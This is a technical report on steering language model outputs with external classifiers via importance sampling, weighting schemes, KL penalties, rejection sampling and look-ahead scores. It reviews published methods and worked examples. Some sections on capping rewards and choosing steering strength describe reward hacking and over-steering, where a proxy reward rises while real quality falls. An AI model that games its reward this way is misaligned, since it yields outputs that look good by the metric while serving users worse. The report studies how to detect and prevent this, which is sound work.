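# Importance sampling for steering language model outputs with an external classifier

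## How a classifier's scores can steer a language model

Importance sampling with an external classifier changes what a language model writes without retraining the model. The classifier is a separate program that estimates how likely a text is to have some property, such as being harmful. A sampling procedure turns this estimate into a weight and multiplies the language model's probabilities by it, so that text with the wanted property comes up more often. Researchers have used the technique since about 2019 to make generated text less toxic or to change its topic and tone, and more recently to make chat models safer.

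Steering with an external classifier is attractive mostly for practical reasons. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) points out that fine-tuning a model is costly and can damage its general abilities, and that developers have to repeat it whenever the objective or the model changes. By contrast, the classifier that Yang and Klein (2021) trained in *FUDGE* needs only output probabilities from the language model, and a user can later swap in a larger language model if it splits text into the same units.

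### From next tokens to whole responses

Those units are tokens: words or pieces of words. At each step a language model takes the prefix (the prompt plus whatever part of the response already exists) and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A random draw picks one token, which joins the prefix, and the process repeats until the draw produces a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities along the way:

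p(response) = p(token 1 | prompt) × p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

The model with these probabilities left alone is the base model.

The classifier gives each text a score from 0 to 1, its estimate of the probability that the text has the property it detects. A score of 0.9 from a detector of harmful text calls for the opposite treatment to a 0.9 from a detector of harmless text. If every text must be either harmful or harmless, a text's two scores add up to 1.

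Bayes' rule joins the two models:

p(response | property) = p(response) × p(property | response) / p(property)

The left-hand side is the distribution one would get by sampling a very large number of responses from the base model and keeping only those with the property. The denominator is the share of responses kept. It is the same for every response, so the rule is usually written without it, as a proportionality: p(response | property) ∝ p(response) × p(property | response). Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues built PPLM, the method in *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), on this formula. PPLM was appealing because anyone could combine a large general model with a very small classifier and immediately get a conditional model.

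More generally, one can multiply the base model's distribution over responses by any non-negative weight and rescale the result to sum to 1. This gives the target distribution, which the sampler is meant to draw from. In Bayes' rule, the weight is the score itself.

The rule also works one token at a time:

p(token | prefix, property) ∝ p(token | prefix) × p(property | prefix, token)

The last factor, which this report calls the look-ahead score, is the chance that the response will have the property once the base model has finished it. A prefix can contain nothing objectionable and still lead to a harmful ending nine times in ten.

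### An example with three first tokens

Suppose a prompt allows only three first tokens, A, B and C, and the base model picks them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the model then finishes the response without steering, the response is harmless 20% of the time after A, 50% after B and 90% after C.

| First token | Base probability | Chance of a harmless ending | Product | Exact target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
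| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.333 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.417 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.250 |
| Sum | 1.0 | | 0.36 | 1.000 |

The products add up to 0.36, so 36% of the base model's responses are harmless. Dividing each product by 0.36 gives the exact target for the first token.

A third of the responses in the target still begin with A. Only a fifth of the base model's responses that begin with A are harmless, but the base model starts with A so often that this fifth is a large group. C is the safest opening but remains the least common of the three. The target also constrains everything after the first token. A response that begins with A must reach one of A's harmless endings, so the steering has to continue to the last token.

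The example uses an unrealistically high harm rate of 64% only to make the shifts visible. For comparison, Einbinder and colleagues report that between 76% and 86% of base-model responses were harmless on three datasets designed for safety research. The share would probably be higher on ordinary prompts.

### Importance sampling and the distance between distributions

Importance sampling has a narrower meaning in statistics than in much of the steering literature. In statistics, it is a way to estimate a property of a distribution that is hard to sample from, by drawing from an easier distribution and weighting each draw to correct for the difference. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) gives the standard estimator, which is the average of the weighted values. Each draw's weight is its probability under the target distribution divided by its probability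 under the distribution that produced it.

In the example, the easy distribution is the base model's and the correct weights for the first token are 0.2/0.36, 0.5/0.36 and 0.9/0.36, or about 0.56, 1.39 and 2.5. The 0.36 is the normalising constant. With a real language model nobody knows it, since it is a sum over every response the model could possibly write. The usual way round this is to use the raw weights and divide by their total. Say that ten draws of the first token give six As, three Bs and one C. The raw weights add up to 6 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.9 = 3.6, of which the As contribute 1.2, and 1.2/3.6 is 0.333, the right answer. (Ten real draws would seldom match the base probabilities so neatly, and the estimate would be off accordingly.)

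A person using a chatbot wants one response, though, not a set of weighted responses. One can pick a response from the set with probability proportional to its weight. Most steering papers instead multiply the next-token probabilities by weights at every step, rescale, and draw from the result. This is not strictly importance sampling, although some of the papers call it that, because the draws come from the altered distribution and carry no weights afterwards that could correct for errors. Statistical guarantees for the weighted estimator don't automatically apply to this method.

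Two measures of the distance between distributions come up repeatedly. One is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap, and it equals the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to any one event. For the first token, the base model's probabilities differ from the target's by 0.267, 0.117 and 0.15, so the distance is 0.267. Over whole responses it is 0.64, because the target gives zero probability to the harmful responses that make up 64% of the base model's output.

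The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the base model from the target is the average, over draws from the target, of log(target probability / base probability). Swapping the two distributions changes the value, and the divergence is infinite if the target allows something that the base model never produces. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.17 for the first token. For whole responses, it is log(1/0.36), or 1.02, because every harmless response is 1/0.36 times as likely under the target as under the base model.

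KL divergence is useful here because it gives an estimate of how many draws are needed. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that roughly exp(KL) draws are necessary and sufficient for importance sampling to be accurate, as long as the logarithm of the weight stays close to its average under the target. In the example, exp(1.02) is about 2.8, which is also the average number of responses one has to draw from the base model to get a harmless one. If only one response in a thousand were harmless, the same calculation would give 1,000.

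### Faithfulness, similarity and two kinds of bias

Faithfulness is how close a steered model's output is to the target distribution, which is different from how close it is to what the base model would have written. In the example, the unsteered model is 0.267 away from the target on the first token. An exact sampler matches the target exactly, so it is 0.267 away from the base model. A high harmless rate by itself is little evidence of faithfulness. A crude sampler that always opened with C and then let the base model finish would raise the harmless share from 36% to 90%, but its first token would be 0.75 away from the target and 0.9 away from the base model.

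Einbinder and colleagues assess faithfulness by analysing how far a next-token distribution moves, in total variation, when an estimated look-ahead score replaces the true one. They also compare the steered response with the base model's response to the same prompt, using a numerical measure of similarity in meaning. Earlier papers mostly measured neither. For example, *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports toxicity, variety of wording, and perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under a larger language model. These are sensible measures, but a method can do well on all of them while sampling from a distribution quite unlike the one given by Bayes' rule.

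The word "bias" also has two meanings here. Distributional bias is a systematic difference between the distribution a method samples from and the target, such as the crude sampler's excess of Cs. Group bias means that the classifier makes more errors on text by or about some groups of people than on other text. Liu and colleagues warn that automatic toxicity classifiers are far from accurate, partly because they rely on spurious features, so they also ran a human evaluation. If one such feature were the mention of a minority, a classifier would mark harmless text about that minority as harmful. Removing distributional bias would not fix this. The weights come from the classifier, so its mistakes are part of the target, and a sampler that matches the target exactly will reproduce them.

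### Where the methods came from

The early methods differ mainly in how they score each possible next token without too much computation. At each step, PPLM used the classifier's gradient, the direction of change that would most increase the score, to adjust the language model's internal activations instead of scoring tokens separately. It typically did this three to ten times per step, while a KL term kept the output near the base model's. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, measured 3.1 seconds per token for PPLM, 0.06 for the unguided model and 0.095 for their own method. GeDi runs a small language model twice, once conditioned on the wanted property and once on its opposite, then uses Bayes' rule to convert the two sets of probabilities into a score for every token in the vocabulary at once. FUDGE went back to a separate classifier, trained on prefixes to predict whether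 the finished text would have the property. DExperts dropped the explicit classifier and multiplied each token's probability by a power of the ratio between two small models, an "expert" trained on acceptable text and an "anti-expert" trained on toxic text. Sitdikov, Balagansky and colleagues (2022), in *Classifiers are Better Experts for Controllable Text Generation*, argued that an ordinary classifier is easier to train than an extra language model. Their method, CAIF, applies any ready-made classifier to the most likely next tokens, and they describe it as an approximation of importance sampling.

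Most of these experiments steered versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019, so their numbers are dated. In the DExperts comparison, GPT-2 Large had a 0.52 probability of producing at least one toxic text in 25 continuations of a non-toxic prompt, as judged by an automatic toxicity classifier. GeDi reduced this to 0.22 and DExperts to 0.13, but perplexity rose from 25 to 60 with GeDi and to 32 with DExperts. Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, later grouped GeDi, FUDGE, DExperts and CAIF as "weighted decoding" built on Bayes' rule. They also showed that a small scoring model added only about 3% to the computation needed to run a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA.

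### Use in 2025 and 2026, and the contrast with blocking

Recent work has shifted from toxic continuations to the safety of chat models. Einbinder and colleagues describe a growing number of methods that reweight next-token probabilities by a safety score. Two of these, CARDS and STARS, both from 2025, use rejection sampling to approximate the reweighted distribution. In their own experiments, Einbinder and colleagues steered Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 E4B. In one comparison, a reweighting method called controlled decoding raised the harmless rate by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points on three datasets at a low steering strength, with standard errors of two to three points on each steered figure. The effect is modest, and these experiments on small open models are not evidence that commercial assistants work this way.

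Many safety systems simply block a prompt or response if a classifier's risk estimate is too high. In the example, a filter that made no mistakes would block 64 responses in 100, and the 36 that passed would follow the target distribution exactly. Weighting and blocking therefore differ only in the other 64 cases, where the filter gives the user a refusal and a steered model gives a harmless response.

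Rejection sampling draws outputs repeatedly until one passes. Yang and Klein grant that this solves the problem in principle but say it can be very inefficient. Their poetry task asked for a second line to a couplet by Shakespeare, with the right metre, rhyme and sentence ending. The base model's measured success rate was 0, so redrawing would have been impractical, whereas FUDGE succeeded 44% of the time.

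One advantage of blocking is that it leaves a response alone unless the classifier flags it. A method that adjusts every token can alter responses that would have been harmless anyway, possibly making them less helpful or less coherent. Einbinder and colleagues treat this as the main defect of existing steering methods. They combine the two approaches by forbidding, at each step, tokens whose estimated look-ahead score falls below a threshold, and keeping the base model's relative probabilities for the remaining tokens.

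## Turning scores into weights

Forbidding tokens that score below a threshold gives them a weight of 0 and every other token a weight of 1. Other methods use the score itself as the weight, the score raised to a power, or the exponential of a reward. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) calls the weight a tilt function. Each choice of weight defines a different target distribution. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) distinguishes between a target that fails to capture what people want and a sampler that fails to reach its target. The choice of weight affects only whether the target captures what people want.

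### Four weights and their targets

Let s be the probability a classifier assigns to a response being harmless. If we weight the base model's responses by s, the target is their distribution conditional on being harmless, as given by Bayes' rule. Keeping each response with probability s would produce samples from the same distribution.

Raising the score to a power a, the steering strength, is like requiring that many independent judges to accept a response (if a is a whole number). At a = 5, a response that scores 0.9 passes 59% of the time and one that scores 0.5 passes 3% of the time. At a = 0, every response passes and the target is the base model. As a grows, the target narrows towards the responses with the highest scores. Above a = 1, the target represents a stricter condition than "harmless, according to the classifier", and nobody trained the classifier to detect that condition.

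Many scoring models don't produce probabilities. A reward model, for example, is trained on people's choices between pairs of responses, and its output r can be any number, including a negative one. The usual weight is exp(r/β), where β is a positive constant and 1/β is the steering strength. Only differences in reward matter, since adding 10 to every reward multiplies every weight by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are normalized. At a strength of 1, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's probability relative to the others by about 2.7.

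Powers of the score are a special case, because s^a equals exp(a × log s), where log s is the reward and a is the strength. Using s itself as the reward gives a milder weight. Since s lies between 0 and 1, the highest score at a strength of 5 gets at most e^5, or about 148, times the weight of the lowest, while using log s puts no limit on this ratio.

A 0/1 threshold gives full weight to responses that score at or above a cutoff and none to the rest. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never produce a curse word but can otherwise behave normally. The target distribution excludes every response that contains a curse word and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. This method requires choosing a cutoff but not a strength, and a small difference in score near the cutoff can determine whether a response is kept or excluded.

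The table below gives the first-token probabilities in the A/B/C example, where the chances of a harmless ending are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9.

| Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| s | 0.333 | 0.417 | 0.250 |
| s^5 | 0.003 | 0.137 | 0.861 |
| exp(5s) | 0.114 | 0.256 | 0.630 |
| 1 if s is at least 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.750 | 0.250 |

With the fifth power, A almost disappears and C, the base model's rarest opening, becomes by far the most common. The total variation distance from the Bayes target is 0.61, not much better than the 0.75 for the crude sampler that always opens with C.

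Yet the fifth power would make no difference if the sampler weighted finished responses using a perfect classifier. Every finished response in the example is either harmless or harmful, so it would score 1 or 0, and the fifth power leaves both scores unchanged. The exponent only changes scores between 0 and 1. In the table, those scores reflect uncertainty about how a response will end, and the fifth power penalises A heavily for that uncertainty, even though one in five of A's endings is harmless. On finished text, a score between 0 and 1 would reflect the classifier's uncertainty about the text itself.

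### Why a KL penalty leads to the exponential

The exponential weight gives the best possible distribution for an objective that developers already use to fine-tune chat models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they adjust a model to maximise its average reward r minus β times its KL divergence from the base model. Korbak and colleagues show that the optimal distribution is the base model's distribution multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled. The result was already known in control theory, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short version of the proof.

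Let p be the base model's distribution, q any distribution one might sample from instead, and t the proposed target, so that t = p × exp(r/β) / Z, where Z is the normalising constant. Write KL(q, p) for the average, over draws from q, of log(q/p). Solving the definition of t for the reward gives r = β log(t/p) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective makes p cancel:

average reward under q − β × KL(q, p) = β log Z − β × KL(q, t)

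The term β log Z does not depend on q. KL(q, t) is never negative and is zero only when q equals t, so the target t is the only distribution that maximises the objective.

It follows that RLHF and steering with exponential weights have the same ideal result, which RLHF approximates by training and steering approximates by sampling. The proof also shows that β is the amount of reward that justifies one more unit of divergence. Without the penalty, all the probability would go to the response with the highest reward, or be shared among several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even if the reward were perfect. Increasing a sampler's steering strength moves it toward the same collapse.

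None of this shows that the reward measures the right thing or how large β should be. Korbak and colleagues concede that their framework offers limited guidance on such settings.

Staying close to the base model also means keeping its faults. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, imagine a political question that the base model answers with a left-leaning response 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values these at 1 and 2. At a strength of 1, the neutral response's share rises only to 23%. If the developer replaces the user's values with rewards of 0 and 3, it rises to 69%. (Since only the difference counts, tripling the strength would have done exactly the same. Changing the reward and changing the strength come apart only when there are more than two responses.)

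### Two ways to use a toxicity score

Ready-made classifiers often detect the unwanted property, such as toxicity, so their score x is high for toxic text. A developer can turn this score into a weight with either (1−x)^a or x^(−a). Both weights fall as x rises, but only the first, with a = 1, amounts to Bayesian conditioning on "not toxic".

The weights (1−x)^a and x^(−a) both favour text with a lower toxicity score x, but by very different amounts at each end of the scale. Suppose two texts score 0.01 and 0.1, both of which most people would presumably call harmless. At a = 5, (1−x)^a favours the cleaner text by a factor of (0.99/0.9)^5, or about 1.6, while x^(−a) favours it by (0.1/0.01)^5, or 100,000. Between scores of 0.9 and 0.99, the factors are swapped. Roughly speaking, (1−x)^a suppresses text that the classifier scores as almost certainly toxic, while x^(−a) favours the text with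 the lowest toxicity score available.

Sitdikov and colleagues compared the two weights in CAIF on 1,000 non-toxic prompts, with GPT-2 Large as the base model and the classifier scoring the 100 most likely tokens at every step. They found that x^(−a) gave significantly less toxic text with better perplexity, and used it in all their later experiments. They measured toxicity with a different classifier from the one used for steering, which makes the result more credible, although the two classifiers may well share some mistakes.

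The weight x^(−5) departs from Bayes' rule but does better, possibly because it acts at every step, even when choosing among harmless continuations. After a non-toxic prompt, most possible next tokens leave the text with a low toxicity score. For any score below 0.1, (1−x)^5 lies between 0.59 and 1, so that weight steers very little until a candidate already looks toxic. Steering earlier with x^(−5) could prevent toxicity if a slightly raised score in the opening words predicts toxicity later.

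The drawback is that x^(−5) also turns the difference between scores of 0.001 and 0.01 into a 100,000-fold difference in weight, so the output now depends on such differences. They probably have more to do with subject and tone than with toxicity. Neither a toxicity measure nor perplexity can detect this problem, because a fluent sentence on a more cheerful subject does well on both.

The samples that Sitdikov and colleagues publish from the smaller GPT-2 Base show the drawback of strong steering. Given the prompt "Her death was first", the unsteered model describes a death declared a suicide and then ruled a homicide. At a strength of 3, news organisations report the death. At 5, people around the world celebrate it "widely and passionately" in one continuation, and the coroner confirms that the woman survived in another. At 10, both continuations describe celebrations, one honouring her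 achievements in science and public service. Similarly, when the prompt is about the suspect in a terror attack, one continuation at 10 says that he has surrendered and is about to rejoin his family.

There are only one or two samples per prompt at each strength, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens, but the direction is what we would expect from the arithmetic. A news report about a homicide isn't toxic, and a sampler faithful to the Bayes target for "not toxic" would keep most such reports. The steered model's output instead changes the subject and even contradicts the prompt.

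In the A/B/C example the toxicity scores would be 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. Weighting the first token by x^(−5) gives C a probability of 0.999, so this weight roughly reproduces the crude sampler.

### Capping the reward

The weight x^(−a) can be written as exp(a · (−log x)), so the reward is −log x, which grows without limit as x approaches 0. A natural remedy is to cap the reward. If it stopped rising once x fell below 0.1, texts scoring 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 would all get the same weight, and their relative probabilities would be the same as under the base model.

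Wang and colleagues tested ceilings on a method called ARGS, which scores the most likely next tokens with a reward model and adds the reward, times the steering strength, to each token's log-probability. They always chose the token with the highest total instead of sampling at random. The base model, Qwen3-8B, answered 1,000 prompts from HH-RLHF, a public dataset about helpful and harmless assistants, at steering strengths of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. GPT-4 then compared 300 of the steered responses with the base model's own.

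Without a cap, the method showed no sign of trouble at a strength of 0.5. At higher strengths, the reward kept rising while GPT-4's ratings fell, until GPT-4 rated more than 60% of the steered responses as worse than the base model's. This pattern is called reward hacking. Capping each token's reward at 5 or 2 lowered the measured reward but improved GPT-4's ratings at the higher strengths, and with the cap at 2 reward hacking did not appear at any strength.

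Wang and colleagues also prove that if each token's reward lies between 0 and B, the KL divergence over a response of T tokens is at most T × B/β, because each token can add at most B/β. Lowering the cap can therefore partly substitute for lowering the strength. The guarantee is weak, though. For 128 tokens, a cap of 2 and a strength of 0.5, the limit is 128, compared with 1.02 for the exact target in the A/B/C example. The proof also assumes random draws and non-negative rewards, but the capping experiment used no random draws and limited rewards only from above. The case for capping therefore rests on the experiment, which covers one model, one dataset and one automated judge.

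Capping has its own drawback, because it treats every response above the ceiling as equally good. On a dataset of Reddit questions, the base model's average reward was 2.95, and controlled decoding raised it to 3.10. Adding a plain cap lowered it to 2.96, erasing nearly all of the gain. For ARGS, the cap made hardly any difference (3.29 against 3.26).

Wang and colleagues prove that the reward between 0 and B that serves the user best takes only two values. Responses that the user values above a cutoff get B, and those below it get 0. The cutoff for each prompt equals the average value to the user of the steered model's responses to that prompt. The weights are then exp(B/β) and 1, which is a softer version of the 0/1 threshold because poor responses become less likely but remain possible.

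In practice they smooth the step into an S-shaped curve and estimate the cutoff from ten candidates. They also shrink B when the candidates for a prompt have similar rewards, to avoid exaggerating small differences as x^(−a) does with harmless text. With the shaped reward, the average score was 3.37 for controlled decoding and 3.40 for ARGS. These averages come from the same reward model that steered the outputs, so they are weak evidence on their own. GPT-4 rated the shaped method's responses at least as good as the unshaped method's in 67% of comparisons on average. A second reward model also scored the shaped method higher in all three tests, though in one the difference was small (−4.52 against −4.58).

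### Choosing a weight and a strength

If the classifier gives a reasonable probability that text is harmless, and the aim is to keep the base model's ordinary responses without the harmful ones, that probability is the right weight. For a classifier that outputs a toxicity score x, the weight is 1−x. A rule with no exceptions, such as a ban on certain words, needs a weight of 0 or 1. An exponential weight, preferably capped, suits a reward that isn't a probability. Raising the harmlessness probability to a power above 1, or using a negative power of the toxicity score, needs a specific justification, such as too much harmful text remaining in the output with the plain score. Anyone who does this should also check what else has changed.

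*Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026), which studies image generators, proposes using the smallest strength for each prompt at which the average reward reaches a chosen level. With an exponential weight, the average reward never falls as the strength rises, so this strength is easy to find. Among all distributions that reach the chosen level, the resulting one also has the smallest KL divergence from the base model.

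The same rule applies to text, at least in theory. Suppose a perfect classifier gives harmless responses a weight of w and harmful ones a weight of 1, and the goal is for 90% of responses to be harmless. In the A/B/C example, 36% of the base model's responses are harmless, so w has to be 16. For a prompt where 80% are harmless, w = 2.25 is enough, and for one where 95% are harmless, no steering is needed. A single fixed w would be too low for the first prompt or higher than necessary for the others.

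The rule assumes that the reward is accurate, however. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies rewards that only approximate what people want, in best-of-n sampling (draw n responses and keep the one with the highest reward) and two related methods. As selection gets stronger, the approximate reward keeps rising, while the true reward has at most one peak and can collapse after it. An algorithm called HedgeTune finds the peak, but its one-time calibration needs samples with true rewards, for example from human raters. Wang and colleagues looked for a similar point by trying a range of strengths on separate validation prompts. They kept the best strength before quality began to suffer, which was 0.5 for ARGS and 1.5 for controlled decoding. The right strength evidently depends on both the method and the reward, so a value from one paper may not suit another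 system.

The clearest sign of too much steering is a classifier score that keeps improving while independent human or automated judges rate the text lower. At still higher strengths, the reward itself may fall as the text degenerates. Wang and colleagues call this over-steering and treat it as a separate failure from reward hacking. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, add that imperfect rewards can make it worse. Repetition and a loss of variety are also signs. Perplexity can fail to reveal the problem, as it did for CAIF.

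KL divergence from the base model is also worth recording, and token-level reweighting makes it easy to compute. At each step the program has both the base model's probabilities and the reweighted ones, so it can compute the divergence between them and add it up over the response. The average of these sums over many steered responses estimates the divergence for whole responses. Korbak and colleagues cite an RLHF experiment in which average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence. If steering behaves similarly, doubling the improvement requires four times the divergence, and the steering strength is too high when the divergence is still rising but the harm rate has stopped falling.

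Comparing steered and unsteered responses to the same prompts also helps, particularly on grim but legitimate subjects such as death, crime and illness. The CAIF samples suggest that the effects of excessive steering strength will appear on these subjects first.

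## Weighting whole responses and weighting single tokens

The weight defines the target distribution, but a sampler must still draw from it. Whole-response reweighting selects among finished responses, which is simple and accurate but can require a very large number of draws. Token-level reweighting generates only one response. It is equally accurate if the weights are true look-ahead scores, but otherwise its output distribution can be far from the target.

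### Selecting among finished responses

In rejection sampling, the program draws a complete response from the base model, computes its weight and accepts it with a probability equal to that weight divided by the largest possible weight. If it rejects the response, it draws another. The chance of drawing and accepting a particular response is proportional to its base probability times its weight, so the accepted responses follow the target distribution exactly. With the weight exp(5s), for example, the program accepts a response that scores 1 every time and a response that scores 0.5 8% of the time.

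Rejection sampling only works if the weight has a known upper bound. Neither x^(−a) nor the exponential of an uncapped reward has one. Rejection sampling also has no fixed running time, which is awkward for a service that has to answer within seconds.

Resampling avoids both problems. The program draws N responses, computes their weights, and picks one response with probability proportional to its weight. This introduces some distributional bias. At N = 1, for example, the output is simply the base model's.

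Suppose half of the base model's responses have a weight of 1 and the other half a weight of 3. Under the target distribution, 75% of responses have a weight of 3. The table gives the share of these responses under resampling and under best-of-n, which always keeps the response with the highest weight.

| Responses drawn | Share under resampling | Share under best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
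| 2 | 0.625 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 0.671 | 0.875 |
| 10 | 0.730 | 0.999 |
| No limit | 0.750 | 1.000 |

Resampling only approximates the target because it divides by the total weight of the responses it drew, not by the expected total. The difference fades as N grows, so statisticians call the method biased but consistent. *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (Ye, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on this bias for a related sampler. The proof uses only the facts that the weights lie between 0 and 1 and that their average is Z, so it applies here too. The KL divergence of the resampled output from the target is at most √((1−Z)/(NZ)) + (1−Z)/(2NZ). This limit goes to zero as N grows, which guarantees that the bias disappears, but it greatly overstates the bias. In the example (with the weights rescaled to 1/3 and 1), the limit for ten draws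 is 0.25, while the actual divergence is about 0.001.

With a 0/1 weight, the only bias comes from sets in which every response fails. In the A/B/C example, 64% of responses are harmful, so all the responses fail in 1.2% of sets of ten. The program can then refuse to answer, or it can keep drawing until a response passes, which is rejection sampling and removes the bias.

As n grows, best-of-n instead converges on the highest-scoring response, however rare that response is under the base model, so it is prone to over-selection when the scores are imperfect. (With 0/1 weights and ties broken at random, it is identical to resampling.) Rohatgi and colleagues compared the two kinds of selection by having a small model complete strings of brackets. They drew 32 candidate blocks of eight tokens at a time and scored them with a learned look-ahead score. Keeping the best block produced a correct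 string 90% of the time, compared with 69% for choosing blocks in proportion to their scores, but it scored lower on their measure of diversity (70 versus 132). Keeping the best block is therefore better for someone who only wants a correct string, but the results will look less like the base model's own range of correct strings.

### How many draws it takes

In the A/B/C example, exp(KL) equals the average number of draws that rejection sampling needs. Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* that this holds for every 0/1 weight, because both numbers are 1/Z when the pass rate is Z. They make the point about single tokens, but the algebra is the same for whole responses.

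When weights vary by degree, the number of samples that rejection sampling needs can differ from exp(KL). Rohatgi and colleagues show that this number depends on the largest ratio of target to base probability of any response, so one rare response with a huge weight is enough to make it large. The KL divergence is an average over the target, so a response that the target rarely produces hardly affects it.

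Chatterjee and Diaconis also bound the accuracy of importance sampling with more or fewer than exp(KL) draws. With exp(KL + t) weighted draws, the typical error in estimating an average under the target is at most proportional to e^(−t/4), plus a term for the chance that the log ratio lies more than t/2 above its average. With only exp(KL − t) draws, the estimate of a certain quantity whose true value is 1 probably falls well short of it. For any chosen margin δ, the chance that this estimate reaches even 1 − δ is at most e^(−t/2) plus a similar term. For a 0/1 weight, both extra terms vanish because every response that passes has the same ratio, 1/Z.

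If one response in 1,000 passes, then t is log(100) for ten draws, and the theorem puts the chance of an adequate estimate at no more than 10%. The actual chance is about 1%, because the estimate is zero unless at least one draw passes. The theorem requires ten million draws to guarantee an average error of 10%, although a direct calculation shows that 100,000 are enough. Chatterjee and Diaconis did not try to find the tightest bounds. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026), which applies their theorem to rare events, derives an error bound that shrinks with the fourth root of the number of draws, so halving the guaranteed error takes 16 times as many draws.

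A shortage of draws can also go unnoticed, because normalised weights add up to 1 however few draws there are. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that below the threshold, the weighted set can consist almost entirely of responses with weights that are unusually low for the target. The estimate then describes those responses, and the normalised weights may show no sign of the problem.

The number of draws needed usually grows exponentially with the length of the response. Suppose a response contains many independent choices between two wordings, which the base model makes evenly and the target makes 90 to 10. Each choice then adds 0.37 to the KL divergence and multiplies the number of draws by 1.44. Twenty choices take roughly 1,600 draws and forty take 2.5 million, though these figures could be off by an order of magnitude or more because the log ratio varies between responses. This is a version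 of a binomial example from Chatterjee and Diaconis. The older method, which sets the sample size by the variance, would multiply the number of draws by 1.64 per choice, because rare, very large weights dominate the variance. *Beyond exponential tilting* describes a case in which the variance is infinite but the KL divergence is finite.

Ordinary language models have the same difficulty with simple rules. Rohatgi and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, for a one-sentence story without the letter "e". Even though the responses were only 32 tokens long, just 6 of 10,000 passed their check, so rejection sampling would need about 1,700 attempts per story.

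### Why look-ahead scores make token-level steering exact

Token-level reweighting can avoid this exponential growth in computation. The look-ahead score V(prefix) is the expected final weight of a response if the base model completes it from that prefix. For a finished response, V is its weight, and for the prompt alone, V is Z, the average weight of the base model's responses.

Completing a prefix starts with drawing its next token. The look-ahead score of the prefix must therefore equal the average of the scores one token later:

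V(prefix) = sum over tokens of p(token | prefix) × V(prefix + token)

The right-hand side is also the number that token-level reweighting divides by when it rescales the products of probability and score. Each step's normaliser is thus the look-ahead score from the step before, and the steered probability of a token is

q(token | prefix) = p(token | prefix) × V(prefix + token) / V(prefix)

For a response of three tokens, with V₀ for the prompt and V₁, V₂ and V₃ after each token, the steered probability of the whole response is

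(p₁ × V₁/V₀) × (p₂ × V₂/V₁) × (p₃ × V₃/V₂) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × V₃/V₀

V₁ and V₂ cancel, leaving the base probability of the response times its weight, divided by Z. This is the response's probability under the target distribution. The same cancellation happens for responses of any length.

In the A/B/C example, the sampler picks A with probability 0.6 × 0.2/0.36, or 0.333. Suppose the base model follows A with a particular harmless ending 5% of the time. That ending raises the look-ahead score from 0.2 to 1, so the sampler picks it after A with probability 0.05 × 1/0.2, or 0.25. The probability of the whole response is therefore 0.333 × 0.25, or 0.083, which matches the target probability of 0.6 × 0.05/0.36.

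Weighting single tokens can take far fewer draws than weighting whole responses. Rohatgi and colleagues show that the number of draws needed per token depends on the largest ratio of target to base probability for a single token. Even if this ratio never exceeds 2, the ratio for a whole response of H tokens can reach 2^H. For a 32-token response, weighting single tokens would then take dozens or low hundreds of draws in total, while weighting whole responses could take billions.

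V is usually intractable to compute because it is an average over every possible continuation. Even estimating V from 100 completions for each of 50 candidate tokens at every step would take a million completions to write one 200-token response.

### Classifiers that judge only the text so far

An ordinary classifier estimates whether the text so far is harmful, not how it is likely to end. Suppose the responses in the A/B/C example have two tokens, the classifier is always correct about the text so far, and A, B and C are each harmless alone. All three first tokens get the same weight, so they keep their base probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At the second token, the classifier gives every harmful ending a weight of 0.

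| First token | Exact target | Filtered at the second token |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| B | 0.417 | 0.300 |
| C | 0.250 | 0.100 |

Every output is harmless, but 60% of them begin with A, when 33% should. The total variation distance from the target is 0.267 for first tokens and the same for whole responses, because the endings after each first token have the right proportions.

The bias comes from rescaling at each step separately. When the filter removes the 80% of A's endings that are harmful, their probability goes to A's other endings, and none goes to responses that begin with B or C. Ye and colleagues give the general formula for this kind of filtering. A response's output probability is its base probability divided by x, where x is the product, over all steps, of the share of next-token probability that the filter kept. For responses that begin with A, x is 0.2, so their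 probabilities rise fivefold. Probabilities double for responses that begin with B and rise by a factor of 1.11 for those that begin with C. Under the target, all of them would rise by the same factor, 2.78.

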